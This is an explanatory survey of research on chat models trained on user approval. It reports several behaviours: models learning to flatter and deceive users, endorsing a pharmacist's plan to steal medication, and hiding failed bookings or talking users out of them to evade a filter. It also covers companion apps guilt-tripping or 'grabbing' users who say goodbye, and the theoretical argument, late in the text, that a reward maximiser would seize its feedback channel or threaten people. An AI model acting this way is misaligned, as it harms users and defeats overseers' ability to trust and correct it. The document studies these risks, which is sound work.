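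In each round of training, the chat model talked with simulated users for one or two turns, and a language model prompted to take the user's point of view rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chat model to give more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. For this they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from single good and bad examples, where other methods need pairs of replies to the same message. The next round started from the adjusted model, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

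The model is not told that manipulation increases its reward. It can learn this only by first producing a slightly manipulative reply by chance, and its safety training made such replies rare. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards says she is thinking of taking medication from her pharmacy and selling it to buy more. The trained model calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so nobody notices. In the advice setting, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks of the risky choice, and users became much more likely to make it. The same training also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

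### Finding the users who can be gamed

Every user in these first experiments gave feedback that the model could exploit, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people who ask for help with gambling would rate honest advice higher than encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed "gameable" users, who rate harmful encouragement highly, with users who don't. The model could read a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

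A little arithmetic explains why such a small group is enough. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by g points and lowers anyone else's by l points, and that a share p of users are gameable. A model that encourages everybody gains, on average,

p × g − (1 − p) × l

points per conversation. With p at 2 per cent, this is positive only if g is more than 49 times as large as l. A model that can tell the two groups apart gains p × g, which is positive however small p is. Being rare therefore protects gameable users only if the model can't recognise them.

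The word "gullible" in a profile might make gameable users too easy to recognise, so the researchers tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable. When the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to encourage users who liked red and to give proper advice to those who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. When the opening messages were identical and the model could learn about the user only from the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and in 20 per cent of the others.

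The colour experiment looks like repetition. Liking red is unrelated to whether a person is easily led, so the model must have learned whom to target from a correlation between a word and a rating, not by thinking about people. In the experiment with identical openings, the model had to respond to how the user behaved, which is closer to what a manipulator would do. But a model can adjust its second message to the user's first answer without planning anything.

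Williams and colleagues also looked more directly for planning by letting a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the model frequently proposed misleading gameable users, almost always for their own supposed good, and sometimes misread a user's message so that the rewarded advice would look kind. In rare cases it stated harmful aims openly. If the written reasoning produces the reply, this is evidence of intent. But the model had learned its behaviour without written reasoning, from rewards for its replies alone, and other studies have found that a model's written reasoning can differ from what determines its answer. It seems more likely that the model was justifying a habit it already had, and the researchers' name for the effect, "RL-induced motivated reasoning", suggests a similar interpretation.

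### Two remedies that partly backfired

Continued safety training hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when Williams and colleagues mixed standard examples of safe and unsafe replies into every round, up to 75 per cent of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on such tests could conclude that it had worked. The tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Models trained on gameable users often scored about the same as the original, and the one trained with 2 per cent gameable users showed no difference at all, presumably because the test questions rarely contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

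The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before the chat model trained on them. The researchers tried several versions, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. The filters often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the chat model still learned to behave harmfully, even though it trained only on borderline conversations that the filter let through.

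In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This is just as bad for the user and harder for a developer to notice. Training can produce such a workaround without the model planning it. Once the filter has removed the lies, the best-rated conversations left are those in which the user gave up the trip without hearing about an error, and training makes those more common.

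### What simulated users leave uncertain

The simulated ratings depend on prompts that the researchers wrote, and some of the situations are artificial. For example, the booking tool always fails, and users who take the risky choice have a good experience in the short term. The experiments therefore show that training finds exploitable feedback where it exists, but not how common such feedback is. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of exploitable users would be enough. This is a good answer about the number of users, but real users also differ from simulated ones in how often they give feedback.

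The conversations were also very short. The researchers tried training over as many as ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. They attribute this to their training method and expect long-run manipulation to become more effective with better methods. They may be right, but their results concern a model that gains from the next rating or two, and are not evidence about slower influence, such as gradually persuading a user that his friends are tiring.

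Williams and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from real people. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human evaluators' judgements taught models to convince evaluators of wrong answers to factual and programming questions, though the stakes were lower than in the therapy setting.

### Competing for an audience

Approval can come from someone other than the person the model is talking to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback,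 they also trained it to predict what each simulated person thought of the two versions.

GPT-4o then checked the texts for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that had learned nothing would win 50 per cent of contests against its untrained version.

| Task | Model | Contests won | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
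| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in the posts. Many of the false claims were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention, and a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. The models made such claims even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

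These figures are less dramatic than those in the paper's abstract, where Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent appears as a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media. The abstract also pairs gains in success with rises in harm that come from a different training method or a different model. El and Zou tested 1,024 products in the sales task, so if each product had one pitch, Qwen's increase there amounts to roughly four extra misleading pitches.

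El and Zou conclude that models succeed by being dishonest, and the election results fit this fairly well. The other results fit less well. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but sold hardly any better, and Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. A simpler explanation is that audiences prefer specific, vivid text, and a model that learns to add detail will sometimes make it up.

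This reading does not require planning. The text-feedback method teaches a model to predict its audience's reactions, which is one ability a planner needs, but on average it raised the problem rates about as much as the method without those predictions. The gain in persuasiveness does seem real. When El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent.

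### Training on real reactions

Meta has published two studies that train on reactions from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They fitted a reward model to a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. They then trained three versions of a chat model, rewarding all three for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3). The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

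In a live test with at least a million messages per version, the weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7 per cent and the weight of 0.3 by 28 per cent. The models' helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 per cent respectively. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Goodbyes also became more common in the models' replies. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72 per cent of replies from the version without hearts, 2.0 per cent with the lower weight and 2.8 per cent with the higher one. Han and colleagues traced this to the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart, because people tend to give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The model with the highest weight sometimes repeated its goodbyes turn after turn when a user typed gibberish, and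 one reply to a greeting was a remark that it had been nice chatting.

This is a very clear case of repetition, because a model that predicted how people react would not expect a heart for saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello. The habit also discourages users from continuing the conversation, and both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts. Makers of companion apps, who want people to keep talking, would have to reward something else.

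The result about 2 per cent of users came from simulated users who rated every reply, whereas only about one in a thousand of Meta AI's messages receives a heart. If gameable users had given 2 per cent of the 100,000 hearts in Han and colleagues' training data, they would have supplied 2,000 examples. It is unclear whether so few examples would be enough for a reward model to learn to treat those users differently, and Han and colleagues did not test this.

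The later study, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 generations of a model trained to be engaging, for the AI characters that users can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators supplied the main reward by choosing the more engaging of two replies. The researchers also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes, but used these predictions only to select training examples. They found data on users' behaviour too noisy to rely on, and consider its use as a reward an open problem.

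Reinforcement learning improved one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation held fixed, so its horizon was a single reply. Meta then compared each new model with the previous one in a seven-day test on real users. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 per cent in the amount of use among those who used them. Choosing models by this test adds a one-week horizon, much as the ten-day test did in the earlier example of a company choosing among feeds.

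The twelfth generation was the exception. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the new model's replies above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, far more than usual, yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9 per cent. The new model used far more emojis. Training had reinforced something that the reward model overrated and people didn't care for, so in this case it had exploited errors in the predictions of users' reactions without influencing the users. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

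A correction of this kind works only when users dislike the result, so it would miss a model that learned to flatter them. The main response metrics that Nie and colleagues list include emojis, needless refusals, preachiness and positive sentiment. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 per cent. None of the metrics measures flattery or users' well-being, so the study can't show whether the characters became better company or only harder to stop talking to.

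### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a deployed product is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

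OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

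A modest change of weights can do this, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 8. If thumbs ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the honest reply scores 8 − 3w overall and the flattering one 6 + 2w. The honest reply wins as long as w is below 0.4, so raising w from 0.35 to 0.45 makes training favour flattery. Several small changes that are each harmless alone can therefore be harmful together.

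Neither of OpenAI's two accounts reports an experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. Approval may also have shaped GPT-4o well before April. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by the blogger ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model learned from users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. People involved in the training told the newspaper that this was called "local user preference optimization". The account is second-hand, but it suggests that the same kind of signal contributed to both the model's popularity and its failure.

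OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. But the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same signals that had encouraged the flattery, so a more flattering model could be expected to pass. The same weakness applies to any system trained on approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive signals from users.

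By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In May it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model first.

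In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery after a few weeks, but it would not protect the man who came to prefer his chatbot to his friends, because he stays satisfied.

Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that GPT-4o planned to win people over. Agreeable replies scored well and became more frequent, which is enough to explain what users saw. OpenAI also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally. Memory gives a model the kind of personal information that user profiles supplied in the simulated experiments with gameable users.

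### How far a model can sway real people

If training did teach a model to manipulate people, the harm would depend partly on whether the manipulation worked. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds. The study included nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

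Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, on how to divide money between two fictitious investment funds, or on which of two fictitious food supplements to take. One group then read cards that argued for one side. The other two groups chatted for at least five turns with the model, which argued for a secretly assigned side. The model had instructions to use manipulative tactics with one of these groups, while with the other it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants stated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

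Another language model measured attempts at manipulation by searching the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal. In the second case Gemini used the tactics without being asked to, but it still had a hidden aim, so the 8.8 per cent is not an estimate of how often it manipulates people in ordinary use.

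More attempts did not reliably bring more success. On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening an existing view, but no better at reversing one or at getting people to invest their bonus. In health, it reversed more opinions than either the cards or the version with only a goal, which was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing views. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

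Some tactics may have been counterproductive. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These correlations are weak, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. Causation may also be reversed, since a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

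Gemini's aim in these experiments came from its instructions. The study is therefore evidence of what a model can do once it has a reason to influence someone, but little evidence of whether training on approval would give it that reason. The participants also had little at stake and met the model only once. Akbulut and colleagues note that the settings they did not study include companionship, romance and mental health, where people talk to a model for months.

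## Companion apps that discourage people from leaving

A companion app offers conversation with an artificial friend, partner or mentor. Most of these apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so their makers gain when people stay longer. This makes the apps the closest existing parallel to an AI that would gain from confining people, although users can always close the app.

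Many users of companion apps say goodbye before they leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found explicit farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations in three sets of chat logs, and more often in long conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still send one more reply.

### How the apps answer a goodbye

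De Freitas and colleagues tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and the researchers expected it to behave differently. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a stock farewell, such as "It's time for me to head out". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers sorted them by hand.

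PolyBuzz tried to keep the user from leaving in 59 per cent of its replies, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5, Chai in 13.5 and Flourish in none. The paper's abstract gives an average of 37 per cent, which excludes Flourish. The abstract also refers to "real farewells", but no real users took part in this audit. It shows how the apps treat a newcomer after four messages.

The manipulative replies used six tactics, sometimes more than one at a time. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon (34 per cent of manipulative replies). Others claimed that the departure would hurt the character (21 per cent), pressed for an answer (20 per cent), hinted at something the user would miss (16 per cent) or ignored the farewell (3 per cent). In 13 per cent, the character spoke as if the user could not leave without its permission. One such reply described the character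 grabbing the user's arm and saying, "No, you're not going."

The five commercial apps gave 1,000 replies to users saying goodbye, and in 50 of them (5%) the character confined the user. This happens only in the story, and the user can still close the app, but it puts pressure on them to stay. How much pressure depends on how seriously they take the character.

### How long people stayed, and how they felt about it

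To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. They could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table gives the averages from both experiments.

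| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, is for the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. It is so large partly because people who got a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing. Those who got the "one more thing" reply stayed about 80 seconds longer. Some of that extra time is ordinary conversation, because people who hear that there is one more thing will ask what it is.

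Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply. After the other replies, anger explained part of the extra writing, as people told the chatbot off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Neither did guilt, which is unsurprising given that they had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. In over two-fifths, the participant answered politely; for example, one person whose arm Jessie had grabbed offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

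A further experiment with 1,160 people compared only the "one more thing" reply and the plain goodbye. The "one more thing" reply again kept people longer, and it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. People who got it expected no more enjoyment from continuing than those who got the plain goodbye. Time spent therefore diverged from value, as it does in a feed, but here after a single reply.

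The last column of the table matters if a system's reward covers more than the current session. A system rewarded only for the current session gains from every tactic. One rewarded for months of use could gain by dropping the arm-grabbing and the neediness, which make people want to quit, but it would keep the hook, which held people longest and did not measurably increase their wish to leave. A longer horizon might therefore replace crude manipulation with a kind that users don't mind or don't notice. However, the ratings come from people imagining an app they had never used, and the hook may become less effective with repeated use. A later summary of the research, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people when they suspect a manipulative motive.

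### Users in longer relationships

Guilt may work better on people who are attached to their companion. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, 13 of whom also shared chat excerpts. One woman decided to delete her app after an exam, and the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. A man told his companion he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to reassure it. While another woman was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else.

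In the most extreme case, a companion on Character.ai threatened suicide when the user wanted to break up with it. She knew it was not a person, but the threat scared her enough that she hesitates to try such a relationship again.

Chen and Hiniker recruited some participants from people who had posted publicly about their relationships, so their study can't show how common such behaviour is. The tactics are not confined to dedicated companion apps, since the man who was tired of studying was using ChatGPT.

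*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, concludes that platforms treat users' relationships with their companions as indefinite by default and do not plan for their ending.

### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Two years before the audit, Chai had published a method for making conversations longer. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-J, an open language model. They had trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue made it bland. They then built a reward model, taking its training labels directly from the chat logs. One version labelled a reply as good if the user kept writing afterwards, and another if the user did not press the button that requests a different reply. A third version required both.

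The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. The researchers tested each version on new users for thirty days. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| A reply counted as good if | Conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| the user kept writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| the user did not request another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
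| both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The paper is an unfinished draft, with an X in place of some figures, but these results are complete. They suggest that what prolongs a conversation is partly different from what brings someone back. Choosing replies by predicting whether the user would keep writing lengthened conversations the most but did the least for retention. Avoiding replies that users rejected did more to bring them back, though this may only mean that the replies were better. Irvine and colleagues did not report what the chosen replies said or whether users were better off.

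Choosing among candidate replies can make a tactic more common without teaching the chatbot anything about keeping people, but it can't produce a new tactic. Suppose the chatbot pleads with the user in 5 per cent of its replies to a farewell, and the reward model always scores a plea highest. The probability that at least one of four candidates contains a plea is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, so the user sees pleas almost four times as often. With sixteen candidates, the probability rises to 56 per cent.

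Irvine and colleagues planned to go further and train the chatbot on the scores. Meta later trained its AI characters to be engaging, but mainly on annotators' choices. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five commercial apps, so engagement rewards alone may not explain such farewells. However, Chai's system may have changed a good deal between the two studies.

### Whether users notice, and what benchmarks measure

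Interface designers use the term *dark patterns* for tricks that steer people against their own interests. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) extended the term to conversation in *The Siren Song of LLMs*. They showed 34 adults, all under 30, eleven pairs of chatbot replies, with a dark pattern in one reply of each pair. Thirty-one participants noticed simulated sexual or emotional intimacy, in a scenario involving a 14-year-old. Only 19 noticed long answers or needless follow-up questions that prolonged the exchange, and only 17 noticed excessive flattery. The paper's counts are not all consistent, with flattery later listed at 25 recognitions, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

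When participants recognised a reply as manipulative, they still preferred it 18 per cent of the time, often because it was comforting or convenient. This fits the farewell experiments, where people objected to coercion and neediness but hardly at all to the hook. User complaints would therefore be a poor way for a company to find its subtler tactics.

Benchmarks avoid relying on users by having language models grade the replies. *DarkBench*, by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to elicit dark patterns. It defines "user retention" as fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, which is milder than the name suggests. This pattern appeared in 77 per cent of the relevant conversations on average, from 41 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 per cent for Llama 3 70B. All of these models date from before 2025,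 so the scores don't describe current ones.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, wrote 368 prompts based on Reddit posts about attachment to chatbots. They distinguished replies that keep the user talking, or present the AI as better than human company, from replies that set boundaries or direct the user to other people. Behaviour that reinforced companionship was much more common than boundary-setting in all four models they tested: Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4. But a follow-up question can count as a retention strategy, even though good listeners also ask follow-up questions. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) still applies these measures to conversations in which a simulated user discloses personal matters.

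A high score on either benchmark is evidence that a model encourages attachment, which could make leaving harder later. But neither benchmark focuses on whether the model tries to keep people from leaving when they say goodbye, so a high score isn't evidence of that.

### Companionship and loneliness

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion (Gault 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. The correlation does not show that companions make people lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to seek one out, or something else, such as moving to a new town, could cause both loneliness and companion use.

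A randomised trial addresses this problem, but for general AI assistants rather than companion apps. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness (p = 0.03), and the difference was still present two weeks after people resumed using AI. Those who took the longer break also met more people in person. Most participants used AI mainly for work, and some said that without it they had asked other people for help. A chatbot may therefore isolate its users a little by being useful, even without any retention tactic. The trial did not test whether companion apps relieve loneliness, as earlier experiments by De Freitas and colleagues found, or deepen it.

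### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that talks a suicidal user out of seeking help might meet that test, but one that tricks a user into chatting for an extra eighty seconds almost certainly would not.

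California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and required operators to remind users they knew to be minors every three hours to take a break. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. The bills signed that day also limit chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). An advantage of time limits is that nobody has to prove manipulation or identify its source.

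The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. Chen and Hiniker describe a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising by the dating company Match Group and requires it to make cancellation simpler. That order addresses obstacles to ending a subscription, but a companion's plea comes before the user reaches the cancellation page. In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.ai, to explain how they earn money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they protect children, though it did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

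### Where the tactics come from

A companion app might plead with a user to stay because a designer instructed it to, because it is imitating people and fictional characters in its training text, or because training reinforced pleas that kept users talking. Only in the last case would the system have learned from a reward to hold on to the people who supply it. De Freitas and colleagues leave the origin of the tactics open, and their audit could not have identified it, because all three would produce the same words.

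Flourish shows that a companion app need not use these tactics. But it differs from the other apps in purpose, and probably also in instructions and training, so the comparison does not identify which difference explains their absence.

Imitation deserves more weight than it usually gets as an explanation for why companions discourage people from leaving. Chai's early chatbot had trained on novels, where lovers beg each other to stay, before any reward model scored its replies. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, including the companion that threatened suicide, which was modelled on a book character with a mental illness. That persona is a more likely source of the threat than a reward for engagement, though both may have contributed.

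Someone with access to an app could separate the causes fairly easily. They could remove the designer's instructions and send the same farewells to see how much the instructions contribute. They could also compare the model before and after training on engagement to see what the reward added. Any pleas to stay from the earlier version would have to come from its other training or from the character's description. Chai ran half of this experiment in 2023, when thousands of users talked to the same chatbot with and without the reward model. Irvine and colleagues counted how many messages those users sent, but not how often the chatbot asked them to stay.

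## The argument that a reward maximiser would take control of its feedback

A companion app that pleads with users may keep them there a few minutes longer, but they still decide when to stop. A far more capable system might gain much more by taking that decision away from them. The argument that it would do so is theoretical and concerns a reward maximiser that plans far ahead and has to work out where its reward comes from.

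### Early statements

According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote in his 2005 book on AIXI that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, might increase that reward by manipulating or threatening them. AIXI is an idealised agent that Hutter had defined mathematically. It considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives simpler explanations more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it, but theorists can use it to study what a perfect reward maximiser would do.

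In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain. Its reward depends on its battery, the condition of its body, and a human teacher. He again lists manipulating or threatening the teacher as a way to get more reward. But he doubts that the robot would hack its own reward system, which he compares to taking drugs, because doing so would probably kill it and leave it little reward in the long run.

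Hibbard also credits Daniel Dewey (2011) with the more general point that such agents may alter their environment to increase their reward, whether or not this achieves anything people want. Hibbard's own 2001 proposal had this problem. He suggested rewarding an AI for the happiness it recognised in human faces and voices, and later saw that the AI might alter people so that they expressed more happiness.

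The idea reached a wider audience of machine learning researchers through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues. They call wireheading particularly concerning when a human is part of the reward process, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They add that an agent won't be inclined to stop once it has found an easy way to get high reward.

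### The magic box and the camera

An agent with an incentive to control its feedback may not act on it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) tries to derive from explicit assumptions that a reward maximiser would. Cohen explains the paper's central thought experiment in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

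This argument starts from a perfect proxy, unlike most worries about reward, which start from a poor one. In the thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can write down the rules of the real world the way a designer can write down the rules of chess for a chess program, so the agent has to learn from experience which actions lead to high reward.

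Two hypotheses fit the AI's experience equally well. The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same, so more experience of the same kind can't show which hypothesis is right.

The agent can test the two hypotheses with an experiment. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The agent receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal hypothesis that reward is the number on the box. No similar experiment could refute the proximal hypothesis that reward is the number the camera sees, because every number reaches the agent through the camera. In the words of the paper's abstract, the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". After the test,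 the agent can get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees, even if the world gets worse.

The same ambiguity arises when the reward comes from a person. Cohen's example is an assistant that treats the words "perfect, that's great" as evidence of success. It might conclude that its reward comes from satisfying the user, from whatever the microphone picks up, or from something in between, such as the user saying the words for any reason. If it believed that the words were enough, it would have a reason to manipulate or threaten the user. If it believed that only real satisfaction counted, it would have a reason to leave the user in charge, since the user might not be satisfied with an AI that had taken over.

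A simple trained system has already exploited a gap of this kind. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an experiment in which people watched through a camera and rated a system's attempts to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that the claw appeared to be holding the ball. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but the system did not need a theory of its reward to learn it.

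Cohen dislikes the common term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful choice of reward would solve the problem. The magic box is as good a reward as anyone could specify, and the agent still goes wrong. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly recommends better-specified rewards for ordinary reward hacking, but for wireheading it recommends systems that cannot come to control their own reward signal.

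### The six assumptions

Cohen restates and defends the paper's assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a human does.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning more, and to act rationally on that understanding.
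3. It is unlikely to have a strong built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses at little cost.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at a game, if winning is possible.

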